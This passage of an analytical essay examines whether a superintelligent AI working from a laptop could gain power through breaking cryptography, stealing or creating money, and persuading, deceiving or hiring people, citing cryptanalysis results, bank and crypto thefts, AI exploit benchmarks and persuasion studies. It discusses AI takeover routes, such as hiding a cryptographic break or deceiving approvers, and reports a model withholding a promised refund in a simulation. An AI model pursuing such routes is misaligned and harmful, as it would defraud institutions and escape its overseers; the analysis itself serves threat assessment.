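The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the new algorithm and called the computing it needs "galactic". Anthropic had shown its findings to several members in advance. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, wouldn't be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat,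 CIRG Says*.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and that nobody knows whether improvements could ever threaten the real standards. The group also found that if NIST scaled the standards up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. Larger keys are the usual defense against a better attack, so that defense would be less useful.

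The result also weakens an argument for structured lattices. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM. They analysed it as if its lattice had no structure, because the best known attacks didn't use any. That was a reasonable way to estimate how much computation known attacks would need, but it couldn't rule out an attack that did use the structure.

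### What outside cryptographers concluded

Reactions differed mostly because people were answering different questions. The head of a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm called the release a "nothingburger". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called it very significant, but said it didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as they work today. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes one reviewer who found the result theoretically surprising. It also quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, who said the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

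Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said that such findings are hard to verify when the machines they require don't exist. Anthropic published a version of its main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This makes an error in the mathematics less likely, but it can't show how a real machine would perform.

Caution about lattice results is sensible because experts make mistakes with them. In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose earlier work inspired Shor's, claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to LWE. Nine days later, three researchers published a proof that it couldn't work. Simon hasn't withdrawn the claim, and Fernandez finds that his latest reply doesn't remove the obstacle.

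Anthropic said its November result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key systems available. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic pattern and are slower to use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says the four papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. Both kinds of result help people judge how strong a scheme is, but neither proves that it has no shortcut.

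Encryption based on unstructured lattices isn't guaranteed to be secure. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) points out that Simon's algorithm, had it worked, would have affected unstructured lattices most directly. Still, there is more reason to trust a scheme each time a strong attacker fails to break it. Vaikuntanathan thinks people should encourage the best AI models to try, since nothing else would increase our trust in cryptography more. These attempts can only build trust if companies publish their failures as well as their successes, including how much effort went into them.

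### Going around encryption

Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) notes that attackers very rarely break modern, established cryptography directly. One alternative is to work out secrets from information a computer leaks, such as the time a calculation takes. The article compares this to looking at a keypad on a gate, where four worn buttons show a thief which digits are in the code.

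Programmers also make mistakes when they turn sound mathematics into software. Before its work on HAWK, Mythos had found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that many programs use to encrypt data. These are ordinary software flaws, and a system that can find them does not need new mathematics.

An attacker can also steal the key. A Register article reposted on SoylentNews describes how Microsoft exposed a signing key in data saved after a software crash. A Chinese group obtained the key and used it to read US government emails. The signatures the group made with it were valid, so they didn't have to be better mathematicians than Microsoft's.

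An attacker can also get around encryption by deceiving an employee. If a thief has a clerk's password, encryption protects the thief's connection to the bank as well as it protected the clerk's. A superintelligent system might therefore never try to break the encryption mathematically. It would have little reason to spend months attacking AES if it could take the key from a badly protected file.

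A mathematical shortcut would still have advantages over a stolen key, which a company can cancel in minutes. The shortcut would work against every key of the same kind, even at organisations whose staff and software made no mistakes.

### Replacing a broken algorithm

If somebody breaks an algorithm and the public finds out, organisations can switch to another. Cryptographers call a system agile if its owners can do this without rebuilding everything around it, but few systems are agile. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, which websites used to prove their identity, was weak. When others broke it in 2017, one in five websites still relied on it, according to *A Close Call* by SandboxAQ, a company that sells security software. The US government plans to finish moving its agencies to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, though the most important systems must switch by 2030 or 2031. Mythos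 found its attack on HAWK in 60 hours, so finding a weakness can be far quicker than replacing everything that has it.

Organisations can prepare by using hybrids, which combine schemes that rest on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recommends them where possible, and so does the review group. If two schemes each had an independent 10% chance of being broken within 20 years, the chance of both being broken would be 1%. A superintelligence would make those chances less independent, because an attacker able to break one scheme might well be able to break the other. Fernandez also warns that combining schemes doesn't by itself guarantee security, because the combination needs its own security argument.

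The review group asked NIST to standardise more public-key systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one, HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as an alternative to ML-KEM.

Switching to a new algorithm protects signatures better than it protects secrets. Once every device stops accepting the old signatures, forgeries are useless. But an attacker who has recorded years of encrypted messages can read them after the break, and switching algorithms doesn't protect those copies. Devices also normally rely on a signature to decide whether to trust a software update, so if attackers can forge that signature, a device needs a second way to recognise the real repair. Makers could build one in beforehand, for example by also requiring a hash-based signature.

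### If a system found a practical break

None of the 2026 results breaks encryption that people use. If a system found a shortcut for breaking it on ordinary computers, that would change the comparison with a person more than any other result so far. One objection to a large advantage was that power depends on what others permit. But computers grant access largely by checking keys and signatures, so a system that could forge them would turn better thinking directly into greater access. Finding such a shortcut would also be strong evidence for (c), because organised groups of mathematicians have looked for decades without reporting one.

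How much the system gained would depend on what it broke. A weakness in one public-key scheme would expose whoever relied on that scheme alone. Green mentions a worse possibility, in which every public-key problem turns out to be easy but symmetric ciphers remain secure. Banks could then still share keys by courier, and hash-based signatures would still work, but strangers could no longer set up a private connection over the internet, which would put online shopping in serious trouble. Breaking AES would expose even more, though it seems the least likely of these on the evidence.

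The system might also keep its discovery secret. If it forged only a few payment orders, investigators would probably suspect a stolen key and might spend months looking for a thief. Switching algorithms can't help until somebody realises that the algorithm itself has been broken.

Even then, some barriers would remain. A forged signature can't reach a computer that is disconnected from any network, and it won't satisfy a bank that phones the customer to check a large payment. The shortcut must also run on a machine that the system can use. Shor's algorithm has been public for over thirty years, but nobody can use it to break RSA on a laptop, because the quantum computer it needs doesn't exist.

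## Obtaining, moving and creating money

A system acting through a laptop would need money for most of its other plans, such as renting servers or paying people to run errands. Some people think it could get this money easily, because criminals already steal cryptocurrency and extort companies over the internet, others get rich there legally, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same on a far larger scale.

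The counter-argument is that a system can't simply give itself money. A bank balance is a record of what the bank owes its customer, and it is worth something only because other people honour it. Banks, central banks and companies keep these records and decide who may change them. Software enforces many of their rules, but people, separate devices and other institutions enforce the rest, so breaking into one computer gets past only some of them. A false entry won't match somebody else's records, and whoever notices can refuse to honour it. On this view, a superintelligence that controlled a bank's computers could set its own balance to any amount and still have trouble spending the money.

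### One transfer from order to settlement

Suppose a German manufacturer owes an Italian supplier €50 million. Details vary between banks, but the payment would go through roughly these controls:

1. The clerk who enters the payment passes an identity check, usually a password plus a code from a separate device.
2. The bank's software compares the amount with the limit on the clerk's account.
3. A second approver, perhaps the company's treasurer, checks the payment and releases it from a different login.
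4. The bank screens the payment. Software compares the names with sanctions lists and looks for anything unusual, and staff review whatever it flags.
5. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without releasing them, signs the bank's payment message. Whoever receives the message checks the signature.
6. The payment settles. The central bank takes €50 million from the German bank's account and adds it to the Italian bank's, and from then on the payment counts as complete.
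7. Both banks reconcile, which means that they compare their own records with the central bank's. The manufacturer does the same with its bank statement and its invoices.
8. If somebody finds a mistake, the German bank can try to recall the money.

Some banks also tie the clerk's code to the payment itself. With this technique, called dynamic linking, the code stops working if anybody changes the amount or the recipient, according to an explanation quoted in Khaleej Times.

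The security module protects the key, but it can't verify that the manufacturer owes anybody €50 million. It will sign a fraudulent order that arrives through the proper channel, so an attacker who gets a false order past the first four controls doesn't need to steal the key or break the cipher.

Recalling a payment does not guarantee that the money comes back. *CBDCs*, by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists finality among the special advantages of central bank money. Finality lets the supplier ship the goods without worrying that the payment will be reversed. But it also means that the German bank can usually only ask for the money back, and the Italian bank can return only what is still in the account. In an Australian case that Khaleej Times describes, intruders made about A$490,000 of transactions from badly protected accounts, and the bank never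 recovered A$140,110, or 29%. It repaid its customers within four days, but that did not take any money back from the thieves.

If five independent controls each stopped 90% of false orders, only one false order in 100,000 would get through. But controls often rely on the same information. A clerk and a treasurer who look at the same falsified screen may both approve a false payment, so the second approval adds very little protection.

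### Who can create money

Commercial banks hold balances, called reserves, in accounts at the central bank. The central bank can create reserves by changing a ledger. If it buys a bond from a bank for €100 million, it adds €100 million to that bank's account, but it must also record the bond as an asset in its own books. An intruder who added a false €100 million would have to invent a matching asset, and the institutions that register bonds keep their own records.

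Most of the money people spend consists of deposits at ordinary banks, which create them when they lend, as the Bank of England explained in 2014. A bank that lends somebody €200,000 for a house adds €200,000 to their account. When the buyer pays a seller who uses another bank, the lender has to hand over €200,000 of its reserves. If an intruder typed an extra €1 million into an account and managed to spend it, the bank would have to hand over €1 million in the same way. The intruder would therefore be stealing from the bank, even though this looks like creating money.

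Making banknotes and coins requires presses, special paper and metal, which a laptop doesn't have. A person could still get notes by deceiving whoever owns the presses. In 1925, Artur Alves dos Reis used forged contracts to persuade a London printing firm to make a huge number of Portuguese banknotes, and he founded a bank with the proceeds. Inspectors caught him when they found notes with duplicate serial numbers.

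Tokens are a much better target for a system using a laptop. A token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. Programs called smart contracts can control who creates new tokens and when. Bitcoin's software issues new coins on a fixed schedule that no company can change alone. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar or another currency. The issuer creates tokens when customers pay in and destroys them when customers cash out. The code's checks may be the only approval required, so a flaw in the code or a stolen key can be enough to create tokens in seconds.

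### Why a false entry isn't yet money

A false entry gives its owner purchasing power only if somebody accepts it, it survives reconciliation, and the owner spends the money before anyone reverses the entry. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief sends a false order for $100 million. The order has a 20% chance of being accepted. If accepted, it has a 50% chance of going unnoticed for a day, during which the thief can spend 30% of the money. On average, the thief gains $3 million. A superintelligent thief whose orders were always accepted would gain $15 million on average. To gain more from the same order, it would have to avoid detection more often or spend more of the money in time.

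Real cases have ended very differently:

| Case | Amount ordered, created or taken | What the attackers got away with | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin flaw, August 2010 | 184 billion coins | Nothing | Users adopted corrected software within a day |
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | About $951 million | $81 million | Banks held or questioned most of the orders |
| BNB bridge, October 2022 | About $570 million | Roughly $100 million to $110 million | Operators halted the blockchain |
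| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Nearly all of it | Exchanges and issuers froze about 4% |
| Paxos, October 2025 | 300 trillion tokens | No attacker involved | Paxos destroyed the tokens in about 20 minutes |

The Bangladesh case involved ordinary bank money. Thieves sent 35 false orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept an account. The orders came through the proper channel, and the New York bank paid five of them, worth $101 million. One payment of $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelt name led the banks to ask questions, and the money was returned. The New York bank stopped most of the theft by holding the other 30 orders for review, partly because an address happened to contain the word "Jupiter", which was also on a sanctions list.

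The remaining $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines opened under false identities. Weekends in two countries and a public holiday in a third delayed the recall, and most of the money disappeared through casinos. Bangladesh later recovered about $15 million. A more careful thief might have avoided the spelling mistake and the unlucky address, and the loss could have been several times larger. But someone would then have had to move several times as much cash through the casinos.

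In the bitcoin case, an arithmetic error in the software let somebody create about 8,800 times as many coins as the rules will ever allow. Developers published a fix within hours, and the users who ran the network switched to a version of the ledger without the false coins. Even if the false coins had stayed in the ledger, they couldn't have bought much. A bitcoin cost about seven cents, so all the real ones together were worth about $260,000, and nobody would have paid the $13 billion that the false ones were worth at that price.

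Paxos, the company that issues PayPal's stablecoin, mistakenly created 300 trillion tokens, nominally worth more than twice the world's annual economic output. Paxos blamed an internal technical error and destroyed the tokens while it still held them. A thief who had received them could have sold some, but only for as much as other traders were offering at the time. The thief would have needed a verified account with Paxos to exchange them for dollars there.

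The BNB bridge moves tokens between two blockchains linked to the crypto exchange Binance. An attacker used a flaw in it to release 2 million tokens that nobody had deposited. The attacker moved about a fifth of their value to other blockchains before the operators, who were few enough to agree quickly, stopped the whole chain. So creating false tokens can be very profitable even when the attacker loses most of the gain.

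The theft from Bybit, another crypto exchange, is the hardest case for the counter-argument. The thieves took ether, an established token with plenty of buyers, so they didn't have to get anyone to accept a false one. The approval step worked as designed and required several people to sign the transfer, but they signed because their screens falsely showed a routine one.

Efforts to reverse the theft mostly failed too. In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators had frozen 4% of the money, had lost track of 28% and could still trace about 69%. Tracing stolen money on a public ledger doesn't return it. The users of Ethereum, the blockchain that records ether, undid a large theft in 2016 by switching software, but they didn't do so for Bybit.

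The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea, so it shows what a state's hackers can do rather than what one person can. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that thieves took $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency during 2025, almost half of it from Bybit. A superintelligence that only matched the best existing thieves could therefore steal more than a billion dollars in a year without any new kind of attack.

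### How AI does against blockchain contracts

Smart contracts are a convenient test for AI systems because researchers can copy a contract into a simulation and measure how much money an attack would take. In December 2025, Anthropic and its research fellows reported results on 405 contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together produced working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550 million in simulated funds. Because some models might have read about these attacks in training, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that people had attacked after March 2025. The best three models succeeded against 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million.

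Human thieves had already found all of those flaws. In a harder test, the researchers gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. At the same rates, the $1,000 in the laptop case would pay for a search of about 820 contracts, which would bring in about $1,060 on average, though most such searches would find one flaw or none.

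That is a poor return, but the cost of searching falls as models improve. The researchers estimated that the simulated takings from the newer contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. That trend should not be extended very far, because a contract holds only so much money and a thief can empty it only once. Thieves also compete for the same flaws. Four days after the AI found one of the two flaws, somebody else used it to take about $1,000.

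OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm published a similar test, EVMbench, in February 2026. It uses about 120 flaws that professional auditors had found in contract code. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out just over 70% of the attacks in the test, compared with about a third for GPT-5, released six months earlier. The models were worse at finding every flaw in a program or repairing flaws without breaking something else. Much stronger models have come out since.

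Both tests support claim (a), that a system does what people can do but faster or more cheaply. Neither test had people attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can take money that no person or group could. Both also end when the simulated money reaches the attacker's wallet, so they omit the later steps, in which the BNB attacker lost most of the gain.

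### Opening an account

Most legal ways of holding money begin with an identity check. Banks must identify their customers, and a company opening an account must name the people who own or control it. A system has no passport and can't be a customer under current law. It would need a false identity or a person to open the account for it.

A small version of this problem held up Claude Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's security tests, when it couldn't get a phone number. But identity checks can fail, as they did with the false bank accounts in the Philippines and with North Korean workers who take remote jobs under other people's names. In 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 American companies, in a scheme that brought in about $17 million. Besides stolen identities, the workers needed Chapman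 to receive their company laptops at her home and handle their pay, and investigators were able to find her.

A person or a program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check. The wallet's owner can pay anyone who accepts tokens, including some companies that rent out servers. Most landlords, shops and tax offices don't accept them, and the large exchanges that turn tokens into ordinary money ask for identification. Issuers of the main stablecoins can also freeze tokens in a particular wallet.

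In 2025, Visa, Mastercard and Google announced services that make it easier for AI agents to pay. Google's has the customer sign a digital "mandate" specifying what the agent may buy. With these services, a person or company is still behind the account, and the account's limits still apply when the agent pays. Coinbase's x402, also from 2025, lets a program pay for an online service in stablecoins without opening an account with the seller. This removes one identity check, but someone still has to fund the wallet.

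These services matter more for the future than for the laptop case. If millions of legitimate agents make payments every day, a bank can no longer treat a payment as suspicious just because software made it. A superintelligent system would then be harder to spot, and honest customers might push for higher payment limits.

### Earning money lawfully

None of these controls stops a system from selling something that people want. The bank checks that the customer meant to pay, and then sends the money. A system could do this openly if one person helped it, or if a company let it trade in the company's name.

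AI agents haven't been very good at making money so far. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15. With newer models and better software, the shop had mostly stopped losing money by December. A copy of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom ended up more than $1,000 in debt after journalists talked the AI into giving away most of the stock, including a PlayStation.

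In Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, each player starts with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, while the only person who tried finished with $844. For a later version that simulates a year of business, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, but Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in February 2026, averaged about $8,000. Some of its profit was unlawful, because it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

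A superintelligence would presumably run a shop very well, but that wouldn't make it powerful within a year. To turn $1,000 into $10 million in that time, it would have to double its money about every 27 days. Trading is unlikely to produce such returns. The most successful investment fund on record, Renaissance Technologies' Medallion, made an average of 66% a year before fees over three decades, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. At that rate, $1,000 becomes $1,660 after a year and takes nearly 14 years to reach $1 million. Small investors can sometimes do better by using opportunities too small for a large fund, but those opportunities can't absorb much money. Renaissance keeps Medallion to around $10 billion because its methods don't work as well with more money.

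Selling software is a more promising way for a fast system to get rich without breaking any rules, since each additional copy costs almost nothing to sell. Eric Barone spent about four and a half years making the video game *Stardew Valley* by himself. It came out in 2016 at $15 and sold more than a million copies in about two months. A system that worked 100 times as fast could do the same work in about 16 days, which would leave most of the year for selling the game.

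Still, a game earns money only if people want to buy it. More than ten thousand new games a year appear on Steam, the main online store for PC games, and most earn very little. A thousand copies of a system could write a thousand games, but those games would compete for the same players' time. Steam also pays sellers some weeks after a sale, asks for their tax details, and can remove them. Earning $10 million is possible, since one person has done about that well. Earning billions in the first year would be much harder, because companies that earn billions usually need large numbers of customers who already trust them.

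### Stopping payments instead of taking them

Someone who only wants to cause damage doesn't need anyone to accept a false entry, but the damage doesn't bring in any money to spend. In February 2026, criminals attacked the American payment processor BridgePay with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, recounts that some shops and local governments could take only cash. The shops' losses earned the attackers nothing unless somebody paid the ransom.

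Defenders can add to the disruption. After an attack exposed customer data in December 2026, the French bank BRED shut down its own online banking for about two days, according to Khaleej Times. The shutdown was probably sensible, but it kept customers from using the service.

Financial authorities warned about this kind of harm through much of 2026. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, summarised by FSB (2026), he warned that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and undermine confidence across markets. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), he asked firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once and to be able to rebuild important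 systems from empty machines.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, raised its rating of cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). One reason is that AI can now turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks, according to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Banks test each fix before installing it, so if too many urgent fixes arrive together, they must either stay exposed or install fixes they haven't tested properly. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defences as well, but only gradually, over the next few years.

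Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worry more about old kinds of attack on a larger scale than about new kinds. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, point out that banks share cloud services, operating systems and payment networks, so one flaw can affect many banks at once. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source software because outsiders can't read its code, though the IMF expects this advantage to fade quickly.

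Central banks have little to fall back on if their country's main payment provider fails. The think tank OMFIF and the security company Giesecke+Devrient surveyed 25 of them for a report published in December. More than 70% said that a 24-hour failure would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Only 8% expected offline payments to be widely available during one. The rest split evenly between expecting limited availability and none, and where offline payments do work, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel, according to *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques* (Jones, 2026).

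Interrupting payments doesn't require a superintelligence. Adrian and colleagues mention failures of the central banks' own systems in the euro area in 2025 and in Britain in 2023, and neither was an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike delayed some people's wages. Payments recovered each time because the records survived.

An attack on the records would be much worse. Britain's National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite data across the financial system. Martin reports that restoring the systems could then take years, and that people who no longer trusted their balances might rush to withdraw their money. Reconciliation normally protects a bank from false entries, but it works only if somebody still has a correct record to compare with, so banks need copies that are disconnected from the network.

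The warnings are judgements, not measurements of what AI can do, and they come from officials whose job includes getting banks to spend more on security. The officials are worried about theft as well as disruption. debater.gr's *ESRB* reports that the European Systemic Risk Board, which in November ranked cyber risk as the main threat to the EU's financial system, also cited serious thefts inside and outside the EU.

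### How far the counter-argument holds

The counter-argument is strongest for creating ordinary money. Greater intelligence doesn't give anyone a central bank's right to create reserves, and when somebody spends a false balance at a commercial bank, the bank pays for it out of its own funds. To get around this, a system would have to deceive several institutions for as long as it wanted to keep spending.

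Tokens are less secure, and speed could make a difference there. A system that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of more than four months to plan during the 20 minutes that Paxos took to destroy its tokens. It could find every buyer in that time, but it could gain at most what they were offering, which would be a tiny fraction of 300 trillion dollars.

The argument shows that anyone stealing existing money has to get past people and institutions, but not that the amounts must be small. North Korea's hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit even though it required several signatures. A superintelligence could plausibly do the same, and doing it without their staff would support claim (b), that it could achieve more than any single person. Supporting claim (c), that it could outdo any organised group, would take a much larger theft, or one from a target that such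 groups had tried and failed to rob.

The argument hardly applies to lawful earning, where speed depends on customers, starting capital and payment delays. It also gives little reassurance about sabotage, because most payment controls exist to stop the wrong person from receiving money, and a saboteur isn't trying to receive any.

How the system got its money also affects what it could do with it. If a data-centre chip rents for $2 an hour, $1 billion in stolen tokens would pay for about 57,000 chips for a year. But a company with that many chips to rent would ask who the customer was, and investigators might be tracing the tokens. A system that had earned $10 million from a game could rent only about 570 chips for a year, but it could show the company where the money came from.

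## Persuading, deceiving and hiring people

A system acting through a computer has no passport or hands, but some people would open an account or carry a parcel for whoever paid them. People also control most approval steps. Requiring a second approval on a payment would protect very little if a superintelligence could talk the treasurer into releasing it. Similarly, a power station with no internet connection would be less safe if the system could get a technician to carry a device inside.

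People who expect a superintelligence to have a large advantage usually assume that it could win over whoever it needed, while those who expect institutions to withstand it assume that enough people would refuse to cooperate.

### Typed conversations with champions and fundraisers

The best measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI and several British and American universities. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online, who had 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers measured how much further opinions moved than after a non-political chat with an AI.

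The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

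| Persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only matched the coached ones. Longer replies let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false.

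This is fairly good evidence for claim (b), that a system can do what no single person can, at least in a short typed conversation. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The same findings are weak evidence for claim (c), that a system can outdo any organised group. Six debaters who each wrote part of a reply could produce as much text as the AI in about a minute and a half, though it might not read well. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so people couldn't use answers they had prepared.

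In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would hinder a system that needed someone's support for a year, but would hardly matter if it only needed a signature the same day.

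Other teams had already found chatbots about as persuasive as ordinary online workers, or more so. The finding that compares them with experts is newer and comes from one project. That project's researchers have published their data and code but only 24 of the conversations, because the rest often contain personal details and people could use them to train more persuasive models. Outsiders can therefore rerun the statistics but can't read most of what the AI told people.

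### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

People risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the donors risked at most £1, but a treasurer who releases a false payment could lose their job. The participants had also signed up to chat with strangers for about £12 an hour, while a treasurer can ignore a stranger's message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier work, AI's effects on people's attitudes and on their behaviour could be uncorrelated, so a lead in changing attitudes doesn't guarantee a lead in changing behaviour.

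But an attacker may not need to persuade anyone to break a rule. A clerk who believes a request came from the boss thinks they are doing their job. Deceiving the clerk could be much easier than corrupting them, and the experiments hardly tested deception.

Criminals sometimes corrupt staff from a distance. In May 2025, the crypto exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support workers to copy data about nearly 70,000 customers. The workers couldn't move customers' money, so the criminals had to use the data to trick the customers. Coinbase still expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million. Giving workers only the access their jobs required, a practice called least privilege, limited what each bribe could buy, and it would have limited a more persuasive briber in the same way.

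In 2002, people told Eliezer Yudkowsky that they would never release a dangerous AI from a sealed computer, so he offered to play the AI while a volunteer played its gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and both volunteers that year agreed to let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes and won only the first. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the three who gave in, or whether it would work outside a game. Five games with volunteers can't show much about how a bank's staff would respond, but they do suggest that people who feel sure they would refuse can be wrong.

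### The €95 million transfer

In February 2026, thieves got Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, to send about €95 million abroad. La Verità's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* gives one of the fuller accounts. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from an unfamiliar number. The sender claimed to be Intesa's chief executive and asked for Fideuram to secretly buy a foreign bank. The thieves then phoned Molesini about the deal, using AI to imitate a lawyer's voice. Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026).

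The story's demand for secrecy made sense to Molesini because an earlier Intesa deal had collapsed after leaks. He also received eleven documents, including a power of attorney that Intesa's chief executive appeared to have signed.

It isn't publicly known which approvals the payments went through, but the available evidence suggests that a second person's involvement didn't help because the thieves had deceived that person too. On the same day, somebody posing as Fideuram's chief executive told the head of treasury to expect a call from Molesini about urgent, confidential transfers, so Molesini's call seemed to confirm what the head of treasury had already heard. An order from Molesini to pay out €95 million should still have looked odd, because he was a non-executive chairman with no role in daily operations. La Verità points out that a phone call to the real chief executive or the real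 lawyer could have exposed the fraud.

Reversing the transfers worked much better in the Fideuram fraud than it did for Bybit. According to Adnkronos' *Truffa da 36 milioni di euro su WhatsApp*, Fideuram's internal security systems raised the alarm quickly. Open's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026) also mentions a warning from a Portuguese bank. A Chinese bank blocked and returned about €40 million, and the authorities seized another €13 million in Portugal.

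Reports differ on how much of the €95 million was recovered. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* gives Reuters' figures of roughly €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which don't add up to the full amount. Gli Stati Generali's *Il falso WhatsApp di Messina, la voce clonata con l'AI* puts the recovered amount at €59 million, and Open quotes a judge who said €39.5 million was lost. The recovered share is therefore between 56% and 62%. Investigators believe the thieves turned at least some of the rest into cryptocurrency.

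People could have carried out the Fideuram fraud without AI, and have carried out similar ones. La Verità reports that the engineering company Maire Tecnimont lost $18.6 million in 2018 to a fraud that used fake emails and someone posing as a lawyer. In 2015 and 2016, a gang stole about €55 million by impersonating France's defence minister, sometimes on video calls in which one of them wore a silicone mask. Humans were still in charge of the Fideuram fraud, but with AI they didn't have to find someone who could sound like a particular lawyer. This supports claim (a), that AI does what people could do but more easily.

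A good voice imitation doesn't always work. Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) reports that the businessman Massimo Moratti wired money after an impersonation call, while a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like his chief executive and asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him. The caller hung up. A superintelligence might imitate the voice perfectly, but it would still have to find out which book the chief executive had recommended.

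In July 2026, before the Fideuram case became public, Intesa Sanpaolo warned business customers in *Cybersecurity and Digital Fraud* (2026) that people were becoming the main target of digital fraud.

### Paying people for tasks

A system with money can hire people instead of tricking them. People already use laptops to hire strangers to translate documents, photograph houses and deliver parcels, and an AI can write the same job advertisements.

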